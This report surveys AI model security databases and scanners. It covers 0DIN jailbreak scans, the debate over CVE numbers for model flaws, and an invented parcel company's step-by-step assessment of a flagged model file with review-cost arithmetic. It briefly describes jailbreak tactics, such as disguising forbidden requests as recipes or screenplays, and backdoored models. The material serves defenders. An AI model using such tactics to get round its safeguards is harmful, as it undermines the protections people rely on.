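Anyone with enough computing power can repeat these tests, because Kimi's weights are public and AVID lists the exact model and probe. The scores may still vary, since language models usually generate text partly at random. Probes with "Cached" in their names are easier to repeat because they reuse stored attack prompts, while atkgen.Tox uses a second model to generate new ones during the test. To compare two models fairly, a company should run the same version of garak with the same settings on both.

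The second collection consists of jailbreak scans from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting AI flaws. In each scan, testers try one tactic, such as disguising a forbidden request as a recipe or a screenplay, usually on several models. Of the 66 jailbreak and prompt-injection reports, 52 have "Multiple Model" in their titles. A company can learn about a tactic from such a report but gets little help in choosing between models.

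There is less evidence about individual online services. Fourteen of the 66 reports name one service, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. Twelve of those are issues, based on a few samples at most. Even a careful test may be impossible to reproduce after the provider updates the model or its filters.

### Scores and reports in the AI Risk Database

The AI Risk Database, which may not have been maintained since 2023, tests different behaviour. To calculate the database's security score, Robust Intelligence searched for the small changes to a model's input that were most likely to produce a wrong answer. For images, it used published attack methods that need only the model's answers, and for text, it substituted synonyms or lookalike characters. Half of the image classifiers gave wrong answers in at least 40% of these attacks, and half of the text models did so in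 at least 14%.

A researcher could repeat many of the attacks, because some of the methods come from the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The published score is harder to reproduce because it depends partly on Robust Intelligence's own software and on which other models the company had tested. A model's score could therefore change even if the model stayed the same.

The reproducibility of user-submitted reports depends on the people who write them. The jailbreak report on Falcon-40b-instruct at least concerns a model with public weights, so a reader can try the prompt on the same version.

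### Should model flaws have CVE numbers?

When each model database has its own codes, a CVE number lets everyone see that two reports concern the same flaw. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend setting criteria for cataloguing AI flaws and bringing them into existing vulnerability systems. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also argues for adding AI standards to the CVE Program, though the company sells products that would use those standards.

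The chip maker NVIDIA, which publishes its own models and so has an interest in the outcome, argues the opposite. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA says jailbreaks and leaks of training data fail both tests because every model is open to such attacks to some degree. It compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query exactly as designed, and places the fault with the application that passed the query on.

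AVID's many "Multiple Model" jailbreaks support the second part of this argument. CVE rules recommend separate numbers for products that do not share the vulnerable code, so one jailbreak that worked on 20 unrelated models might need 20 numbers, none of which would come with a fix. But the lack of a fix alone does not rule out a number, because the same rules recommend assigning one whether or not a fix exists. NVIDIA also accepts a possible exception for models deliberately trained to contain a backdoor, because each is a specific file that a number would help users identify and remove.

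The CVE Program has not excluded models. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) forbid the organisations that assign numbers to decide solely on the type of technology, and they name AI as an example. The other relevant rules divide the risks in this section fairly clearly:

- An attack that merely evades detection should not get a number, unless the product explicitly claims to detect that specific pattern. Many jailbreaks probably fail this test.
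- General-purpose malicious code must not get one, so a model that somebody built purely to deliver malware would not qualify.
- A product that somebody has modified to make it malicious may get one, which leaves room for a backdoored copy of a genuine model.

In practice, CVE numbers are mostly assigned to the software around a model. The CVE Program's AI working group had drafted guidance by October 2025 and stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models themselves, according to *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). For example, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. The record lists the affected versions, so a customer knows what to update.

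CVE records often omit flaws in online services. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to those on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks. A customer who finds no CVE entries for an OpenAI service therefore cannot conclude that it has had no flaws. Other providers assign CVE numbers to some flaws in their online services, as Microsoft did for one in its Azure AI Face Service.

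Cybersecurity Dive reported that in August 2026 the CVE Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in certain software. The change did not create a scheme for numbering flaws in the models themselves.

Jailbreaks may get severity scores before they get identification numbers. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic is drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, modelled on CVSS, the system for software flaws. A score could help a company decide which jailbreaks to test for first, even if nobody can fix them completely.

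### Which database covers which risk

The table shows what each database is designed to cover, so "yes" does not mean the database catches every case. A dash means the risk is outside the coverage that the database's operators describe. File scans also depend on whether the scanner supports the format.

| Risk | Insights DB | JFrog | VirusTotal | AI Risk Database | AVID | CVE and NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
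| Hostile code in a model file | Yes | Yes | If it has analysed an identical file | Yes, in some formats | — | Only flaws in the loading software |
| Backdoor in the model's calculation | TensorFlow and ONNX | ONNX | — | — | — | Possible under the rules |
| Custom code in the repository | Some configuration data and linked models | — | If it has analysed an identical file | Known flaws in linked code | — | — |
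| Vulnerable libraries | — | — | — | Known flaws in linked code | A selection | Yes |
| Backdoor planted by training | — | — | — | — | Possible as a report | Possible under the rules |
| Wrong answers to manipulated inputs | — | — | — | Scores for some models | Some tests | — |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | — | — | — | A few user reports | Yes, for some models | Mainly flaws in applications |
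| Flaws in online services | — | — | — | — | Some reports | Depends on the provider |

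## Using the reports in an organisation's risk assessment

### How people read the labels

A scan record protects a company only if somebody reads it correctly and acts on it. Digregorio and colleagues, who tested Hugging Face's scanners with their own exploits, also surveyed people who work with models to find out how security labels affect them. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover the 53 who had loaded or shared a model. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity. The researchers did not tell participants that the survey was about security, because that might have made them worry about it.

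Thirty-nine of the 53 respondents (73.6%) said that a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable loading shared models. Some extra comfort is reasonable because scanners catch attacks. The answers do not show how much more comfortable they would be, or whether they would skip other checks.

The survey also tested the effect of a reassuring name. Participants saw two short programs that loaded a Keras model and differed only in whether a setting called safe_mode was on. With it on, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number of people worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to eight. Four of those eight were cybersecurity specialists, so only four of the other 44 participants were still worried. But the same researchers had found several ways to run hostile code with safe_mode on.

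PyTorch's weights_only setting, which accepts only numerical arrays and simple values, raised average comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers think its plainer name may be one reason. Another may be that users have to supply the model's code separately, which some could see as a new risk.

The 53 participants were volunteers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the researchers treat the results as indicative only. Even with a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the 73.6% would be about 60% to 84%.

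A Safe record shows only that one scanner found no threat it recognised in one version of a model on one date. Vendors encourage enterprises to read more into it, as Protect AI did when it launched Insights DB and told them they could browse a list of models "deemed safe to use".

Developers' online discussions show that some distrust the tools. Nguyen and colleagues collected 312,868 apparently security-related posts from Hugging Face and GitHub. They found complaints that scanners flagged harmless model files and that tools missed attacks, including one complaint that misspelled prompts could fool a prompt-injection detector. The study does not report how many developers consult scan records or what they do after a warning.

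Only 320 of the posts, about one in 1,000, mentioned a CVE number, so a company that searches only the CVE list will miss most of what developers discuss. However, it will miss fewer security problems than that figure suggests, because many posts concern crashes and incompatible software that would never qualify for a number. Of the posts the researchers sampled and read by hand, 13.3% had been collected in error and did not describe a security problem. In the 753 relevant posts they kept, they recorded 85 instances of unsafe deserialization.

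There is less evidence about organisations. Briefly's *Businesses are finally asking whether their AI is secure* reports that 64% of business leaders in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* said they assessed the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The figure covers AI tools in general, so it does not show how many of the leaders' companies inspect model files or look them up in a public database.

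### One assessment, step by step

Suppose a parcel company wants to use the image-recognition model jameslahm/yoloe to find damaged boxes in photographs. The company is invented, but Insights DB does contain several conflicting records for this model.

The assessor first records the repository, the version hash, and the name and SHA256 value of each file that the company's software will load. The list of files matters because a warning may concern a file that the company does not need. Mend.io, which reviews Hugging Face's warnings, says in its guide *Hugging Face Unsafe Models* that it does not select a model for review if the only file with a warning is training_args.bin, because ordinary loading ignores that file. A company that intends to train the model further may load training_args.bin, so it should keep the file on the list. The assessor also records any custom code, linked models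 and software libraries, which need separate checks.

The assessor then opens the Insights DB record for the model's version hash, reads Hugging Face's labels for each file, checks JFrog's result and searches VirusTotal for the SHA256 values. The assessor notes each result as "warning", "no threat found" or "not assessed". A missing record, a queued scan and an unsupported format count as "not assessed". Disagreement between scanners is normal. JFrog warns that its scanner, Xray, may flag a model that Hugging Face does not, and vice versa.

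The assessor then checks whether each scanner supports the file's format and when it last scanned the file. The newest yoloe scan in the records described earlier dates from June 2025, nearly a year and a half ago, so it could have missed attacks that the scanner had no rule to detect at the time. JFrog's documentation says that Xray scans every few hours to analyse new and updated models quickly, but not how often it rescans old ones. The company can get an up-to-date scan by running a free scanner such as ModelScan on its own copy of the file, which takes seconds.

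Next, the assessor checks the June scan's two threat codes, PAIT-PKL-101 and PAIT-PYTCH-101. Both warn of code that runs when the file is loaded, at the milder "Suspicious" level. That is enough reason not to open the file on an ordinary work computer, even for a quick test. The warnings do not identify the suspicious code, so someone has to inspect the file with Fickling, as JFrog advises. In a YOLO model, a harmless use of getattr is a likely explanation for the warnings.

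The company can now block, review or accept the model. It should block a model if the code steals data, opens a connection for an attacker or does anything else that doesn't belong in a model. It should review a model with an unexplained warning if it needs the model and has no good substitute. It can reasonably accept a model if a suitable, up-to-date scanner found nothing and the model comes from an established source. It should treat a model that no scanner could assess like one with an unexplained warning.

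The parcel company may not need a review at all if the same owner's safetensors model, yoloe-v8m-seg, is accurate enough on photographs of boxes.

If only the PyTorch file is suitable, the company can convert it to safetensors. Converting a pickle file normally involves loading it first, which runs any hidden code. The company should therefore convert it on an isolated machine with no passwords, valuable data or network connection, and copy only the new file off that machine. Loading with weights_only switched on is safer, but no YOLO model in the PickleBall tests would load with that setting.

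Keras's safe_mode is a weak substitute for isolation. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". Before version 3.11.3, Keras ignored the setting without warning when it loaded files in the older HDF5 format.

After testing a model, a company can keep it isolated by running it under an account with few privileges, blocking outgoing connections and keeping access keys off the machine. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers recommended such measures, but that full sandboxing was too complicated for most projects to adopt. A small company may find it easier to set up one isolated machine for all its models than to design protection for each.

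Whatever the decision, the assessor records the version hash, the databases consulted, the date of each scan, the evidence for or against each warning, the person who decided and any conditions, such as "no network access". A saved copy of each scan record is useful because the online version may change. The company should also keep its own copy of the approved files so that employees do not download a later version by mistake.

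The last entry is the date of the next review. Because vendors keep adding detection rules, a review every few months is a sensible starting point. A new model version, a flaw found in the loading library or a report of an attack on a similar model should prompt an earlier one. Since Insights DB may still show the old scan, the company should scan the model again itself with a current scanner.

Different reports are useful at different points:

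| Step | Where to look | What to take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | Hugging Face's file pages | Version hash, file names and SHA256 values |
| Look it up | Insights DB, JFrog, VirusTotal and Hugging Face's labels | Warning, no threat found or not assessed |
| Check format and date | Scan dates and vendors' documentation | Whether a suitable scanner examined the file, and when |
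| Read the threat code | Insights DB's knowledge base and JFrog's threat pages | When the code runs, and whether the vendor alleges harm |
| Block, review or accept | JFrog's printed evidence and researchers' reports | Whether the warning is right |
| Convert or isolate | CVE and NVD entries for the loading library | Which library versions have known flaws |
| Record the decision | Saved copies of the records above | What the company knew at the time |
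| Look again | New scans, CVE entries and accounts of attacks | What has changed |

AVID's reports belong in a separate test of how the model behaves, which the company needs even if every file is clean.

### When a manual review pays

A manual review costs money, and most warnings are wrong. Whether to pay for one depends on the chance that the model is malicious (*p*), the loss if the company loads a malicious model (*L*), the share of malicious models that a reviewer would recognise (*d*) and the price of the review (*C*). The review prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so it pays when:

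p × d × L > C

All the costs in this example are invented. Suppose a malicious model would cost the company $500,000, a review costs $1,500 and the reviewer recognises 90% of malicious models. For *p*, take the 1.4% of warnings that Ali and Case confirmed in their sample of 10,000 models. The review is then worth:

0.014 × 0.9 × $500,000 = $6,300

That is more than four times the price of the review. With these costs, a review breaks even when *p* is 0.33%, or one correct warning in 300. If *p* is 1.4%, it breaks even when the possible loss is about $119,000.

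For an unflagged model, *p* depends on the scanner's recall and the file format. The next table uses the probabilities calculated earlier from a base rate of 8 malicious models in 10,000. The pickle rows also use the earlier assumption that one model in ten contains pickle data.

| Model | Chance that it is malicious | Value of a review | Worth $1,500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.4% | $6,300 | Yes |
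| Unflagged, 94% recall | 1 in 20,000 | $23 | No |
| Unflagged, 56% recall | 1 in 2,700 | $167 | No |
| Unflagged pickle file, 56% recall | 1 in 270 | $1,667 | Just |
| Not assessed, any format | 1 in 1,250 | $360 | No |
| Not assessed, pickle file | 1 in 125 | $3,600 | Yes |

At 94% recall, a typical unflagged model is worth a full review only if the possible loss exceeds $33 million. An unassessed pickle file is worth reviewing even though it carries no warning, which is a practical reason to distinguish "not assessed" from "no threat found".

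The weakest assumption is that every malicious model would cause a $500,000 loss, because many are researchers' demonstrations. If only two in 41 correct warnings concerned real-world malware, as in Ali and Case's spring scan, the value of reviewing a flagged model would fall from $6,300 to about $307, less than the review's $1,500 cost. The review would then be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded about $2.4 million.

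That result favours starting with a cheap check. Suppose an employee can compare the file sizes with the model's description and read the list of imported functions for $50. Even if only two in 41 malicious models do real damage, this check is worth its cost if it catches 15% of the damaging ones. It would have caught lqc_model, whose supposed language model was 10.2 kB. The company can save the full review for files that still look odd, or for machines where an attack would be especially costly.

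The 1.4% is also an average for recent uploads, so a company should probably use a lower figure for a widely used model from a known organisation and a higher one for a new upload from an unknown account.

### Automatic blocking and human review

Some products automate the decision to allow or block a model. According to Protect AI, Guardian can stop models that fail a company's security checks from entering production. JFrog offers approval rules through its AI Catalog. Automatic blocking takes effect immediately, applies the same rule to every employee, and can also cover downloads started by a program.

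The drawback of blocking flagged models is that it also blocks harmless ones. At the rate in Ali and Case's sample (565 flagged models in 10,000), a company that checks 200 models a year would get about 11 warnings annually, and roughly one warning every six years would be correct. Reviewing every warning at $1,500 each would cost about $17,000 a year.

Blocking all the models would be cheaper if the company could easily replace them. Under the original assumptions, a review costs $1,500, and the 10% of attacks that the reviewer misses add an average loss of $700. A nearly risk-free substitute is therefore the better choice if it costs less than about $2,200 to adopt. Replacing a model that a team has spent months building on would cost far more, so a review would make more sense.

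A human reviewer who sees one real attack in six years may start to approve warnings out of habit. A written checklist and an occasional planted test file would help the company check whether the reviews still work.

Reviewers also need to know what a database means by "unsafe". Mend.io gives each model one of four statuses: No Findings, Unconfirmed Unsafe, Confirmed Unsafe or False-Positive. Its researchers run an automated analysis and then read the code. According to the guide, they confirm suspicious code as unsafe if they establish malicious intent. But the files in its ten confirmed examples do things such as opening a web browser, starting a debugger or printing a message, and two run a file named malicious.py. None of the notes describes stolen data, so a customer has to read the note beside the status to judge the danger.

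Mend.io selects models for this review from those that already have a warning, and prioritises popular ones. The review can therefore remove false alarms but will not find attacks that the scanners missed. A little-used model may stay Unconfirmed Unsafe indefinitely, so a company that needs it will have to do the review itself.

JFrog's automated second check is faster than a person, but JFrog still raised false alarms about harmless Lambda layers in the live test on Hugging Face.

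It makes sense for most companies to have software hold every flagged or unassessed model until a named person releases it. Each release should apply to one set of file hashes, so that the software holds the model again if a file changes. The company can block a model outright when it has evidence of hostile code or when its policy forbids the model's format. It also needs a deadline for reviews, because employees who wait weeks for an answer may download the model on a machine that the software does not cover.

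### Fitting the steps into official frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a general structure for this work. It is voluntary, and version 1.0 dates from 26 January 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House ordered the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), but those changes would not affect how a company checks a model file.

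*NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* describes the framework's four functions. Govern means building a culture of risk management, which here includes deciding who may release a blocked model and what the company means by "unsafe". Map means establishing the context, including the model version, its purpose and the data its machine can reach. Measure means analysing the risk, which includes looking up the model, reading the codes and estimating *p* and *L*. Manage means setting priorities and acting on them by blocking, reviewing or isolating the model and checking it again later.

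NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI lists 12 risks. Scan records mainly help assess two of them, information security and components from outside suppliers. They do not cover others, such as false statements or harmful bias, so a company cannot base the whole assessment on a Safe verdict. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which may give operators more specific advice. Companies that already use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework can also consult the preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*.

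A second NIST document, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), recommends that organisations use risk registers, which are lists of known risks, to inform an overall profile of the enterprise's risks. The parcel company might record its decision in an entry like this: "Unexplained code in an image-recognition model; average loss before review, $7,000; model isolated; next check in March." Senior managers could then compare this risk with others, such as a warehouse fire.

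The average loss of $7,000 is the 1.4% chance multiplied by the invented $500,000 loss. A register entry should also give the range, because the average falls to about $340 if most malicious models are demonstrations. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) says the draft revision is meant to help organisations describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 7 December 2026.

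### Do the databases prevent compromises?

No published study appears to have compared how often attackers compromise organisations that do and do not use these databases. The existing studies measure how many malicious files a scanner detects, how many warnings are correct or how comfortable people feel. A company can reasonably infer that detecting a malicious file before loading it prevents some attacks, but nobody has measured how many.

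Such a study would be hard to do. Suppose that each year one company in 1,000 suffers an attack through a downloaded model, and that consulting a database halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 47,000 companies that consult the database and 47,000 that don't for a year. They would also have to separate the effect of the database from the effects of other precautions, since companies that look up models are probably careful in other ways.

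Vendors could collect more modest evidence sooner. A company that sells a download filter could publish how many models the filter blocked, how many of those were confirmed as malicious by independent reviewers, and how many customers later found an attack the filter had missed.

Any such study should also count how many models people load, because people who feel reassured by screening may load more and offset some of the benefit. If screening halves the chance that a model is malicious, but a team feels safe enough to load twice as many, it will load about as many malicious models as before. The survey found that scanners make people more comfortable, which suggests this could happen, but it did not show that anyone has loaded more models as a result.
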